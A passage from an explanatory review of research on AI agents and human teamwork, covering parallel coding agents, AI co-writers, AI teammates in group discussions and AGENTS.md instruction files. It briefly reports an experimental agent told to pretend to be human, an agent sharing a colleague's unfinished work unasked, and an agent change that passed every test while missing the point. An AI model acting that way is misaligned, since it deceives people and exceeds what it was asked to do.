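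Other changes merge without warning but fail later. For example, one agent might write a function that returns a list, while the other writes code that expects the function to return a dictionary (a collection of labelled entries). Because the edits are in different places, the merge doesn't flag a conflict, and the mistake appears only when the program runs.

On tasks like the sorting example, a single agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 62% of the time when it had both requests. Two of these agents working at the same time, unaware of each other, succeeded 16% of the time. On tasks like the list and the dictionary, the success rate fell from 86% with one agent to 57% with two.

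Mediratta and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which two separately correct solutions don't work when combined, so the drop from 62% to 16% is weak evidence about the agents' ability to cooperate. Two programmers who had never heard of each other would presumably fail at most of these tasks too. It is more revealing that telling the agents about each other made no significant difference, and that letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents generally wrote about the right things, but they read messages late or not at all, or agreed to a design and then didn't follow it.

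Both tests compare their results with those of one agent that has all the information, so they show a weakness but not that anything is lost relative to human teams. Two human programmers given the same pairs of requests might also forget to read messages or break agreements. Khatua and colleagues contrast their result with human teams, where extra members usually help, but they didn't test any human teams.

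The agents also worked with nobody watching. In a company, the two programmers might discover over coffee that they were both changing the sorting, and either could tell their agent. Programmers who write the code themselves have a reason to ask who else is working on it. A useful study would test whether they still ask after handing the job to an agent and moving on to something else.

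## What is lost when writers work with AI?

Co-authors depend on each other's judgement because they can't test whether a paragraph works the way a programmer can test a change to code. They make many of these judgements without discussion.

For example, two council officers are writing a report on their town's buses. He has drafted the chapter on fares, and she is drafting the one on routes. She fixes two spelling mistakes in his chapter without asking. She would also like to cut his opening paragraph, but she leaves a comment instead: "Great data! Could we maybe start with the price rise?" He understands that "maybe" is politeness and that she wants the paragraph gone. Her chapter is in the same folder, but it is full of notes in capitals, so he doesn't read it yet. When he writes the conclusion, he leaves out his usual jokes because her chapter has none.

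By the end of the day, the writers have settled whose text each of them may edit and how heavily, how to soften criticism, when a draft is ready to share, and what tone the report should have.

Researchers have found similar habits in real co-authors. *AnchoredAI* (2025) summarizes work by Jeremy Birnholtz and Steven Ibara, which found that co-authors tend to comment when they don't trust each other and are more likely to edit the text directly when they do. The same edit can therefore be friendly from one person and rude from another. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026), Yin, Chiang and others asked eight colleagues to act as editors while a researcher typed an essay. Most didn't change the text directly, because they wanted to be polite and not encroach on the writer's work. Even on Wikipedia, where anyone may edit, contributors defend "their" passages, and according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis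 of Competitive Editing in Wikipedia* (2021), the community uses policies and norms to discourage this.

This tact takes time and can fail. If he had taken "maybe" literally, the dull paragraph would have stayed. A partner who needs no tact might even improve the text.

### Forty minutes to make advertisements

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) tested this by recruiting 2,234 people in the United States online in October 2024 to make ads for a think tank's annual report. They randomly assigned 976 to work with another participant and 1,258 to work with an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Partners had a chat window and a shared workspace where they could write a headline, main text and description, and choose or generate a picture. They had 40 minutes to submit as many ads as they could, and the best could win $100. The agent could do everything a person could except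 submit an ad. Participants learned only afterwards whether their partner was human.

They made 11,024 ads, and the teams exchanged 182,607 messages. Another 1,168 people then rated the ads on scales from one to seven.

| | AI partner compared with human partner |
|---|---|
| Ads per person | 5.8 instead of 3.9 (50% more) |
| Ads per team | 5.8 instead of 7.6 (24% fewer) |
| Text quality | 0.32 points higher |
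| Image quality | 0.14 points lower |
| Raters' own likelihood of clicking | No significant difference |
| Messages sent per person | 56% more |
| Share of messages about the task | About 47% instead of 38% |
| Share of social and emotional messages | About 46% instead of 57% |
| Direct edits to the text per person | 73% fewer |

Whether the first two rows show a gain or a loss depends on what the AI replaces. If an employer with two people gives each an AI partner, the employer gets about 11.6 ads instead of 7.6. Replacing one of the two people with an AI yields 5.8. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so a person with no partner might have made five ads, or seven. The procedure may also have slowed the human pairs, since both people had to confirm each ad before submitting it. On the other hand, AI partners don't drop out, and the comparison leaves out 83 human pairs, 14% of the total,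 in which one partner dropped out or timed out.

Missing text may explain part of the difference in text quality. Raters judged whether the text was "present, clear, relevant, and engaging", and people with an AI partner completed the headline, main text and description 15 to 17 percentage points more often than human pairs did. Some of the blanks could be failures of tacit coordination, if each partner in a human pair assumed that the other would write the description.

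The finding of lower image quality is probably out of date, because the agent used image tools from 2024. A third difference, which may last longer, is that the texts people wrote with the AI resembled each other more than those written by human pairs. This similarity is a loss for a charity that wants to try out fifty different ideas, though not for one that needs a single good advertisement.

Ju and Aral then ran 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. Ads from the two kinds of team did equally well in clicks, cost per click and time spent reading the report. Ads with better-rated text got slightly more clicks, so Ju and Aral estimate that the AI raised the click rate by about 1% by improving the text. At the average rate of 0.14%, that is 14 extra clicks per million views. The estimate assumes that the better text caused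 the extra clicks, which the experiment didn't test.

### Fewer pleasantries, more instructions

In one human pair, one partner apologized for going to get coffee and the other answered, "No worries, take your time." People with an AI partner were more likely than those with a human partner to give directions, such as asking for a picture of a professional at a desk.

The shift from social talk to task talk is smaller than the percentages suggest. People with a human partner sent roughly 22 messages each, about 13 of them social or emotional. People with the AI sent roughly 35, about 16 of them social or emotional. So those with the AI sent no fewer social messages, and mostly added task talk. A language model sorted the messages one at a time, and it may have counted many replies like "great, thanks" as social.

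The agent's instructions probably account for some of the extra talk. Ju and Aral told it to consult its partner before every action, keep the partner engaged and pretend to be human. A human partner could fix a comma without asking, while the agent had to propose the change and wait for an answer. 94.5% of the agent's partners still recognized it as an AI, but 43% of people with a human partner also suspected an AI or weren't sure. Those people may have been less friendly than they would have been with a partner they knew was human, so the experiment could understate the social difference.

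The talk also developed differently over the session. In human pairs, the share of messages about the task fell from 41% in the first third to 31% in the last, while the pairs typed more into the ads. In teams with the AI, the share stayed at about 55%. The drone crews with a program as pilot likewise didn't ask questions less often with practice. People seem to need less discussion once they know how their partner works. However, Ju and Aral's agent had to ask before every action, so it couldn't learn to work without asking. The comparison therefore doesn't show what an AI partner could do without that requirement.

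Social talk may also have been useful. In human pairs, people whose share of social and emotional messages was ten percentage points higher submitted about 0.4 more ads. But the success may have led to the talk, since partners who have just finished an ad have a reason to congratulate each other. In teams with the AI, Ju and Aral's figures imply only about 0.05 more ads for a ten-point increase in task talk, which is too little to distinguish from zero, although they write that it "produced higher productivity." The evidence linking task talk to better-rated ads in these teams is statistically stronger, but the link is also small and only a correlation.

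After someone first praised the AI's work, its share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points in the next three minutes compared with the three before. Praise led to no such increase in human pairs. This fits the idea that people feel no obligation towards a machine. Many people would hesitate to give a colleague more work because they did the last piece well, since that can seem unfair.

### Asking a friend or asking a machine

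Writers talked about this kind of obligation before chatbots were common. In 2022, Gero, Long and Chilton asked 20 creative writers when they would turn to a person for help and when to a computer (*Social Dynamics of AI Support in Creative Writing*, 2023). Six of the writers used SudoWrite, an early AI tool for fiction, while the others mostly talked about imaginary programs.

Many of the writers worried about imposing on people. One would have liked his fiancée to edit his whole book, but she had a full-time job. Another felt comfortable asking for feedback only if she could return the favour. A SudoWrite user pointed out that you can't walk up to somebody in the middle of the night with an idea for a story. Using a computer also spared them embarrassment. One writer expected not to feel self-conscious with a program because the two would have no social relationship outside the editing.

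But the writers went to particular people for particular reasons. A writer from an Indian family sent stories to her brother when she wanted to know how another Indian reader would take them, and stories about girlhood to a friend who also wrote about it. One novelist knew his readers' tastes so well that he could take a certain person's dislike as a sign that a passage was working. Such knowledge of readers resembles a transactive memory system, but it covers taste as well as expertise. It also helps readers to know the writer. One poet admitted that writers often ask for criticism when they want encouragement, or the reverse, and a reader who knows a writer's habits can tell which one "What do you think?" is asking for.

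No writer in these interviews asked other people for help getting words onto the page. Instead, they stood at a desk, leafed through a thesaurus or used a program. So for most of them, an AI that supplies the next sentence doesn't replace a human helper, but one that comments on a finished draft might.

In *Inspo*, Huang, Gautam and colleagues (2023) gave eight creative writers an editor that let them request suggestions from AI models or from crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay. Over a week, the writers asked the crowd workers less and less, because the AI answered faster and its suggestions were more consistent in quality. The crowd workers were strangers, however, so their help had none of the advantages of working with a brother or an old friend.

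*From Pen to Prompt* (2024), a study of 18 creative writers who already used AI, found that they chose deliberately which parts of their work to delegate. Some took only ideas from the AI and wrote the sentences themselves, while others had it write up ideas of their own. A human collaborator might well resent being asked to write up someone else's ideas without contributing any.

### Whose agent is it?

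Most of these writers worked alone. Co-authors who bring AI into a shared document also have to fit it into how they already work together. In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2025) gave 30 people in 14 groups, mostly university staff and students, a shared editor for a week. Anyone could create an agent, such as a reviewer or a grammar checker, and call on it in a comment. Everyone in the group could see, use and change every agent.

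People rarely edited each other's agents. Of the 11 changes made to agents after they were created, the creator made ten. All but two groups described agents as belonging to whoever had made them. "I considered his agents to be him. Kinda," one participant said. Yet nearly all the groups thought it was fine to use someone else's agent. They also treated the agents' suggestions as shared property. People accepted 136 suggestions that agents had made in reply to comments, and in 48 cases the person who accepted the suggestion hadn't written the comment. They took an hour on average to accept these, compared with two minutes for replies to their own comments, which left the suggestions for whoever opened the document next to handle.

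The software had no rule about any of this, but within a week the groups extended their habits about passages to a new kind of object, apparently without much negotiation. Here, at least, AI didn't stop people from coordinating tacitly with each other.

The agents took no part in these norms. Groups treated them as tools, and only two participants wanted them to show more initiative. When agents worked through a whole document, they left 376 comments, from which the writers accepted only 16 suggestions. People complained that there were too many comments and that some were too long. They preferred to select a sentence and ask about it, which showed the agent exactly where they wanted feedback.

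Lehmann and colleagues designed their agents to comment and never edit, because they knew from earlier research that co-authors can take edits as criticism. Ju and Aral's agent had to ask before editing, and Yin and colleagues' agent could only propose changes for the writer to accept. In each case the designers decided how politely the AI would behave, so the experiments don't show whether it could have judged this for itself. The rules were also fixed, so the agents couldn't adapt as trust grew, whereas human co-authors start to edit each other's text directly.

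### Reading over the writer's shoulder

It is harder to build an AI editor that can detect when a draft is ready to be seen. Yin and colleagues had 48 people write an essay about smartphones with GPT-4o as their editor. In one version, the AI commented only when the writer asked. In the second, it made suggestions while the writer typed. The third added a cursor that moved through the text and typed the AI's suggestions letter by letter, as a person would. Each person wrote the main essay with one version and tried the other two on shorter pieces.

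Some writers liked getting suggestions as they wrote, because they could fix problems at once or pick up an idea when they were stuck. Others found that the AI interrupted thoughts they hadn't finished. One ignored a suggestion because "I was gonna write it anyway". The AI could see the words on the screen but not what the writer planned to add. Google's Team Agent made a related mistake when it shared a colleague's unfinished poster.

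The AI's cursor made writers feel that they understood the AI better. One writer saw that it was working in one section and carried on in another, much as human co-authors keep out of each other's way. But the cursor also made people feel watched, and one stopped halfway through a sentence to see what it would do. The model received the whole text at once, and between suggestions the cursor followed rules that imitated a person reading, so much of the time its movement showed little about what the model was doing.

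The researchers had timed their eight human editors and used the results to decide how often the AI should make suggestions. If it intruded more than a person would, the reason was probably the timing of its suggestions rather than their frequency. But no participant wrote with a human editor, and the researcher had prepared the essay for the earlier test in advance, so the human editors had no half-formed thoughts to interrupt. The complaints therefore point to a weakness in the AI, but they don't measure what writers lose by working with it instead of a person.

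### In the text or between the authors?

There is only weak evidence that the text itself gets worse when writers work with AI. In the one experiment that replaced a person with an AI, raters preferred the text of the ads written by human-AI teams, and the public responded equally to ads from both kinds of team. The exception is that texts written with AI are more alike, which is noticeable only when comparing many of them. Ads of a few lines are also an easy case because they don't need a consistent voice over 200 pages. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) cites professional writers who had trouble getting AI systems to keep one.

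Working with AI may plausibly weaken writers' relationships with each other, but nobody has measured this. Ju and Aral's participants were strangers who had 40 minutes together and no reason to expect to meet again, so they had hardly any relationship to lose. The obligations that writers are glad to avoid may also do some good. A writer who reads a friend's chapter in return for help with her own learns how the friend works, and the friend will be a better reader of her work next time. If both ask a machine instead, they avoid embarrassment and obligation but know less about each other's writing. One writer whom Gero and colleagues interviewed felt that there was "more of me in it" when a suggestion came from her brother, because of their relationship.

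Co-authors usually return such favors partly by giving credit, but *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) cites research showing that people are less likely to disclose an AI's contribution to a text than a human collaborator's. Although an AI doesn't need the credit, a co-author may need to know that it helped. If the officer who wrote about bus routes had used an AI without saying so, her colleague couldn't tell whether an odd sentence in her chapter was a considered opinion that called for a tactful comment, or something she had never thought about and would happily let him delete.

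## Does an AI teammate change how the people work together?

A robot scrub nurse could hand over every clamp on time and still cause the surgeon and the anaesthetist to talk to each other less. Most experiments with AI teammates would miss this, because they measure how well the AI does its own job or how well the whole team performs. A few researchers have instead studied how the people work with each other.

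An AI teammate might change how people work together for at least three reasons. It could take up time people would have spent talking to each other. People could expect less of a machine and put less effort into a team that includes one. Or they could adapt to the AI's style and carry it into their conversations with each other. If lost talking time is the problem, a quieter AI would help. If low expectations are the problem, an AI that everyone takes for a person should do no harm. If people adapt to the AI's style, the effect depends on how it writes, whether or not anyone knows it is a machine.

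### A climber in a storm

In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), Nia Nixon and six colleagues studied 80 undergraduates in 33 groups. Seventeen groups had three students, and 16 had two students and an AI teammate. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes the task. A climber is stuck near a summit with a storm coming. Each group has about 18 minutes to decide in a text chat whether to send a rescue team, and to justify the decision to the authority that must approve it. Midway through, the students learn that the climber ignored weather warnings and set off without registering a route.

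The AI, "Clever Lamarr", had instructions to behave like a fellow student rather than a helpful chatbot. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model from 2025. The management consultant Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, points out that each of the AI's messages could be at most 50 tokens, or about 40 words.

The researchers used Group Communication Analysis, a method that compares the meaning of each message with that of earlier ones. It measures responsivity, which is how closely a person's messages relate to what teammates have said, and social impact, which is how closely teammates' messages relate to what that person has said. If one student writes that a helicopter can't fly in this wind, a reply asking whether rescuers could climb up before the wind gets worse would count as responsive, but a remark about what the newspapers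 will say would not.

| Average | Students with an AI teammate | Students in all-human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Responsivity | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Social impact | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Sense of belonging | 4.58 | 5.27 |

Students with an AI teammate were about a third less responsive, and their messages had about a third less impact. They also had a weaker sense that everyone had an equal say. That difference was clearly significant, while the difference in their sense of belonging was borderline after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The comparison groups had a student in place of the AI, so the results show a loss from replacing a human teammate with an AI.

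The AI wrote the most in all 16 of its groups, but its messages contained less new information than the students' messages did. The groups did not ignore it, and its social impact was similar to the students'. The students' messages were as informative as those in all-human groups, but the students built less on each other's ideas. The method probably misses some of their responses to each other, because a reply like "yeah, exactly" shares hardly any meaning with the message it answers.

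The researchers found that the gap didn't widen around the news about the climber's recklessness, and they conclude that it appeared immediately. But with only 33 groups, they could have detected a gradual change only if it was large. Graffius adds that the study had no strong measure of decision quality, so these groups may have decided just as well.

Other comparisons had broadly similar results. RC Trust's *When AI joins a team, team dynamics change* summarizes an experiment in which small teams brainstormed and then got a third member, either a person or an AI. Teams that got an AI felt less connected and less like a group. In *Coordinating Minds*, a 2026 conference poster, students in all-human teams reported learning more from each other and considering ideas more inclusively than students in teams with an AI did.

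These ratings are hard to interpret because the AI is part of the team that people are rating. In RC Trust's summary, people identified less with the AI than with their human teammates. If someone feels close to a colleague but indifferent to the AI, their average closeness to the team will be low even if their relationship with the colleague hasn't changed. The measures of who responded to whom don't have this problem, so they are the more interesting part of the rescue study.

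### Who does the talking

The AI's talking time is an obvious possible cause, since it was the most talkative member of every group it joined. Students felt less valued in groups where the AI took up more of the conversation (r = −.52), but with 16 groups, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.03 to −.81. Nobody varied how much the AI talked, so the cause could also run the other way. An AI will fill more of the chat when two students have little to say to each other.

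The groups with an AI also had one person fewer. Suppose three students write 20 messages each, 60 in all, and each responds to one in five of the messages from the others. Each student then responds to 8 messages. If two students write the 60 messages between them, each responds to 6 of the other's 30. If an AI joins these two and writes 30 of the 60, each student responds to only 3 of the other student's 15 messages, plus 6 of the AI's. The students still respond to one in five messages, but their responses to each other fall from 8 to 6 because there is one student fewer, and from 6 to 3 because the AI writes half the messages.

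The rescue study compared only the first and last of these cases, because it had no groups of two students alone. Its measures are averages rather than counts, which may remove some of the effect of group size. However, each student wrote less in the groups with an AI. This suggests that group size isn't the whole explanation, because we would normally expect each person to say more in a group of two than in a group of three.

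An earlier experiment from the same laboratory, however, found that students with an AI teammate were not significantly less responsive than students without one. In *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025) had 179 students rank 15 items, such as matches and a compass, by how useful they would be after a crash landing. Again, some teams had three students and others had two students and an AI, this time running on GPT-4. The AI's messages were nearly three times as long as the students' and often repetitive. Even so, students with an AI were slightly more responsive on average, at 0.092 compared with 0.08, and their social impact was no lower.

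There were 37 teams of each kind, more than twice as many as in the rescue study, so a small sample does not explain the missing effect. Evidently, neither a long-winded AI nor the absence of a third student is enough to make people respond less to each other. The task may explain the difference. When everyone is ranking the same 15 items, almost any message overlaps with the previous one, whereas a moral argument can go in many directions.

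An AI can even out how much each person talks. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) describes an earlier study in which groups of sports fans predicted baseball results together. When the groups included reactive AI agents, which respond to others rather than take the initiative, a few people were less likely to dominate the discussion. If talking time matters, it also matters whose time the AI takes, because an AI that interrupts the most talkative person could leave more room for everyone else.

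### The AI that was a person

Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, had teams of three fly a spacecraft through a series of rings in virtual reality. One member steered left and right, another steered up and down, and the third controlled the speed. Each saw only part of the surroundings. Ten teams had three people. In 12 others, two people flew with "Alice", an experimenter using a voice changer. The researchers introduced Alice as a state-of-the-art AI that could talk and understand speech.

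No AI took part, so the experiment can't show how a real one would affect a team. It also doesn't isolate the effect of believing that a teammate is an AI, because the teams differed in other ways. Alice was an expert, while the person controlling the speed in the all-human teams was a beginner who learned along with the other two. The experimenter playing Alice also used a keyboard and an ordinary screen instead of a headset, and had trained to act consistently from trial to trial. It would have been better to have the experimenter play the same role in every team and tell half of the teams that Alice was human.

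The teams with Alice got through fewer rings (p = .0001), even though they included an expert. The gap was significant for the two smaller ring sizes, which demanded closer coordination, but not for the largest. The size of the gap is less certain, because the overall difference is statistically much stronger than one would expect from the separate results for the three sizes.

People who flew with Alice spoke less often and more briefly. Qin and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed to the lower scores, but it can't be the main cause, because the gap was just as clear in trials where the rules forbade talking. How people used the speed control is a better clue. Alice pressed it about as often as a human did, but the people in Alice's teams pressed theirs much more often than people in all-human teams. They may have been correcting for a partner they didn't trust or whose expert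 flying they couldn't predict.

Qin and colleagues also recorded pupils, blinks and brain waves. People flying with Alice had wider pupils, which usually means that someone is more alert or working harder. Pupil width doesn't depend on what people will admit in a questionnaire, and this result makes it less likely that they had simply stopped trying. But their pupils may have widened because they pressed the controls more often, which is itself extra work. They also blinked more, which the researchers take as a sign of either lower engagement or a heavier mental load. The researchers used the brain recordings to measure how closely the two participants' activity matched. Teams with and without Alice differed significantly in only one of four frequency bands, where the match was closer in the teams with Alice.

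Low expectations of Alice don't seem to explain the poor results, because the gap in performance was clearer in the third session than in the first, even though people had come to think better of Alice. After the first session, they rated Alice as less helpful than other participants rated a human in the same seat. By the third, the ratings were about equal and trust had grown. Perhaps three beginners who learn together gain something that two beginners and an already trained expert don't.

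Schmutz, Outland and colleagues concluded in a 2024 review that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust, and that trust tends to fall over time because people overestimate the AI at first. Alice's reputation may have improved because a competent person was behind it. Believing that a teammate is a machine seems to change how people behave, but not always for the worse. In the drone experiments, which varied belief more cleanly, people who wrongly thought their human pilot was synthetic gave the pilot more suggestions and liked the pilot more.

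### Kevin, Stuart and Bob

If people don't recognize a teammate as an AI, low expectations of machines can't affect how they work with it. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) recruited people online for ten-minute typed discussions in groups of three. The groups ranked survival items, debated an ethical dilemma or wrote something creative. Some groups were all human, and others included one or two AIs. Members appeared as Kevin, Stuart or Bob, and the researchers didn't mention that any of them might be an AI. The main analysis covers 905 people, who had limited success in telling afterwards which teammates were AIs.

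The AIs were told to be either supportive or contrarian. Contrarian AIs made people feel less psychologically safe, meaning less able to speak up without risking embarrassment, and outside raters judged the discussions worse. Supportive AIs improved the discussions and left psychological safety unchanged. These effects remained when Yan and colleagues controlled for how well each person had detected the AIs.

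So an AI can help or harm a group even when nobody minds that it is an AI. The two personas had different effects, which shows that the AI's behavior matters and not only its presence. But a human who contradicted everybody would probably have a similar effect, and no group included a person with the same instructions. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about how supportive and contrarian teammates affect a group than about how AI teammates do.

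It also shows less about relations between people than the large sample suggests. Of the 905 participants, 266 had two AIs as partners, so they had no other person in their group to treat differently. Another 361 had one person and one AI as partners, as the students in the rescue study did.

### Catching the AI's words

*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) is the most direct test of whether people carry an AI's language into conversations with each other. In the first experiment, 97 people used ChatGPT 4o to answer five customer complaints. The AI suggested warm, empathetic replies for some participants and formal ones for others. Each participant then talked face to face for about five minutes with an experimenter who didn't know which version they had used.

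People who have just discussed a complaint about films will naturally say "film", with or without an AI. To allow for this, the researchers counted how many words in each utterance had come up in the speaker's own session with the AI, and how many had come up in the session of someone who had used the other version. "Sorry", for instance, was common in the warm sessions and rare in the formal ones.

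spillover = overlap with one's own AI session − overlap with a session from the other version

The averages were 3.00 and 2.79 words per utterance, a spillover of 0.21 words (p = .0185). In a second analysis that adjusted for utterance length and differences between people, use of the AI's words rose 16%, with a margin of error from about 1% to 36%. Riedl and colleagues describe this as roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance, but their averages imply about one extra word in every five utterances. The effect is probably real, but a colleague would be unlikely to notice it.

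In the second experiment, twenty groups of three or four people spent 40 minutes on a video call working out which treasure chests in a puzzle were cursed. At fixed intervals, an "AI" gave them prerecorded hints. After the AI used a term for one of the main parts of the puzzle, teams used that term in a larger share of their mentions of that part. The increase was about 6 percentage points greater than for things the AI hadn't mentioned. The rise was about 15 points when the hints were useful and the voice sounded human, and about 6 when equally useful hints came in a robotic voice. People seem to borrow fewer terms from something that sounds like a machine, which fits the idea that they expect less of it.

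Riedl and colleagues argue that the AI influenced the teams' attention, shared mental models and cohesion as well as their vocabulary. But every team had an AI, so the experiment compares kinds of AI and doesn't show what changes when an AI replaces a person. Teams would surely also have picked up terms from a human quizmaster. Borrowing a word isn't necessarily a loss, either. If two technicians call a bracket "the duck" because an AI suggested the name, they understand each other as well as if they had thought of it themselves.

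People can adapt to an AI without imitating it. In the survival task, Choi and colleagues' AI acted like a chairperson, planning and summing up, while the students working with it used more social language than those in all-human teams (about 12.6% of their words, compared with 9.6%). The analysis appears to treat messages by the same person as independent, so this difference is less certain than its p-value suggests. In the advertising experiment, by contrast, people with an AI partner devoted a smaller share of their messages to social talk. In the rescue study, students responded less to each other but didn't pick up the AI's repetitive manner at all, so imitation is an unlikely reason for the change.

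### Five weeks with the same AI

All these groups met only once or a few times. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 17 student teams that worked with the same AI teammate for about ten minutes a week over five weeks. They limited the AI to roughly 30% of the messages so it couldn't dominate as Clever Lamarr had. In nine teams it questioned quick agreement, and in the other eight it encouraged quiet members and pointed out overlooked contributions.

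Students expressed much less agreement and used less social language when replying to the AI than when replying to each other. Their trust in AI before the course didn't predict how helpful they found the AI teammate, but they rated it more helpful in weeks when it wrote more. People may treat a machine less warmly than a classmate and still judge it by what it does.

Students called the encouraging AI an "annoying cheerleader" and a "yes-man", and always rated it less helpful than others rated the questioning one. But although its teams at first gave lower ratings to how well they combined ideas and handled disagreements, they ended up giving higher ones (p = .015). The AI may have gradually taught them to include each other. Or they may have bonded over their annoyance, as the researchers suggest, since the teams that found the AI least helpful improved the most. Teams that start with low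 ratings also have more room to improve. There were no all-human teams for comparison, so it isn't clear whether either kind of team did better or worse than it would have without an AI. Still, results from a first session may not predict those from a fifth, and the rescue study had only one session.

### Asking the machine instead

An AI can also reduce contact between people without joining their conversation, if it is easier to ask than a colleague. Employers have some reason to encourage this, because *The Cybernetic Teammate* found that individuals with AI at Procter & Gamble performed as well as teams without it. Nobody has measured whether programmers with AI ask their colleagues fewer questions, but an experiment from November 2026 suggests that people turn to AI instead of each other in everyday life.

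Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most had used AI mainly to get things done rather than for company. Those who gave it up for two weeks met more people in person, spent more time socializing and felt slightly less lonely. They also reported asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to an AI. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey, but the participants were not work teams, and they knew what they were giving up, which may have prompted some to make an effort to see people.

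The evidence from workplaces is weaker. *AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) summarizes a survey in Harvard Business Review of more than a thousand desk workers. Trust and coordination were at least 20% lower among those who turned to AI instead of a teammate. The researchers think asking a colleague helps build trust, so people who ask AI miss that chance. But low trust and poor coordination could also be the cause, since people who distrust a colleague, or can never get an answer from one, have good reason to ask AI instead.

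## Can explicit instructions replace tacit coordination?

If an AI teammate misses what people leave unsaid, the obvious remedy is to give it explicit instructions. The Google teams could have given their agent a written rule against sharing unfinished work, and a hospital could give a robot scrub nurse a list of instruments in the order they are used. Many software projects already write similar instructions for their coding agents. How much a team needs to write down depends partly on what it expects of the machine, and researchers have argued about that for more than twenty years.

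### Teammate or tool?

According to *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004), people doing joint work have to agree to work together, be able to predict each other and redirect each other when priorities change, and maintain common ground. The agreement, called a Basic Compact, is usually tacit. It commits people to put the team's goals ahead of some of their own short-term goals, correct misunderstandings, and warn the others before dropping out.

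The article describes an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display. Everyone had access to the information, but the display didn't show who had noticed it, so the brigade commander called one of his staff to check. Klein, Woods and colleagues concluded that explicit procedures alone would probably not be enough. They expected that some future machines might join a team the way a young child or a novice can, taking language literally and anticipating poorly.

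Other researchers ask for less. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, say people must at least be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, start from interdependence, the ways people and the machine depend on each other to get the job done. A designer who started from autonomy would ask whether a robot nurse can pick the right clamp by itself, while one who started from interdependence would also ask how the surgeon finds out, in time to object, that the robot is reaching for the wrong one.

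The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the comparison of AI to a teammate. According to *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), he and others would rather build "supertools". They argue that words like "teammate" play down human responsibility and creativity, and encourage designers to imitate people instead of using what computers do best. The review adds that this is not the majority view.

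If AI is a tool, much of what earlier sections counted as missing is no loss, because people don't expect tacit signals from a tool. But the user still has to do the work of coordinating, mostly by giving explicit instructions. Calling AI a tool also helps little when an agent files bugs and messages colleagues on its own initiative, because it can still annoy a vice-president. Qadri and colleagues reject both "tool" and "teammate" for their Google agent, because "tool" implies that the organization needn't rethink anything and "teammate" implies an equal partner.

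A BritCHI 2026 paper suggests that the two sides are partly answering different questions. RC Trust's *Tool or Team-Mate?* explains that the paper separates what a system does, how people experience it, and what role and responsibility it should have. A robot nurse might hand over clamps unasked, and the staff might thank it, while the hospital remains responsible for a clamp left inside a patient. So someone can share Shneiderman's worry about responsibility and still want the robot to anticipate what the staff need.

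Whether instructions are enough may also depend on the type of team. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts the experiments in 53 papers into five types of team. In one study it cites, a person and an AI check faces at the entrance to a building. In another, two people and an AI photograph targets from the air. A list of instructions might be enough for the first team but far from enough for the second.

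### Instruction files for coding agents

The most common written substitute for tacit coordination is a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent loads at the start of each session. It lists the steps for building and testing the program, the project's conventions, and what the agent should leave alone. More than 60,000 public repositories had one by early 2026.

Projects have different preferences. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found rules about code conventions and quality in 74.4% of repositories. Among the rules on code review, 7.0% call for checking style and 7.7% discourage nitpicking it. An agent that followed the average habit of programmers would annoy one group or the other, so these preferences are worth writing down.

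In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether the files help agents complete tasks. They collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such a file. Four agents attempted each task with no file, with an AI-generated file, and with the developers' file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and the generated ones lowered it by 2%, but neither difference was statistically significant. Generated files increased the cost by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

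The agents did act on the files. When a file mentioned uv, a program for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which caused the extra cost.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found much the same with two newer agents and 17 tasks. Claude Code passed 24 of 45 runs without a context file and 25 of 45 with one, while OpenAI's Codex passed 30 of 51 without and 29 of 51 with. With so few tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a fairly large effect. Khatri also read the near misses and concluded that the agents had lacked skill rather than knowledge of the project. In one, the agent was supposed to renew a login token before it expired, but it retried after a failure instead. The distinction between skill and project knowledge is less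 clear than Khatri suggests, because a colleague might mention in passing that "we always renew them early."

Results on speed conflict. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that agents with an AGENTS.md file finished in a median of 70 seconds instead of 99 and produced about 20% less output on average. The contents of the file may matter more than whether there is one. In one of Khatri's three projects, the file included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its average time dropped from 45 minutes to 34. This result comes from only five tasks, and on another project the file made Claude slower. But it is a plausible example of one written sentence replacing a warning that a colleague would otherwise give.

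### Passing the tests and missing the point

In these experiments, success mostly meant that the code passed its tests. That is a poor measure of what the veteran in the invoice example knew, because the agent's change to the client's file also passed every test.

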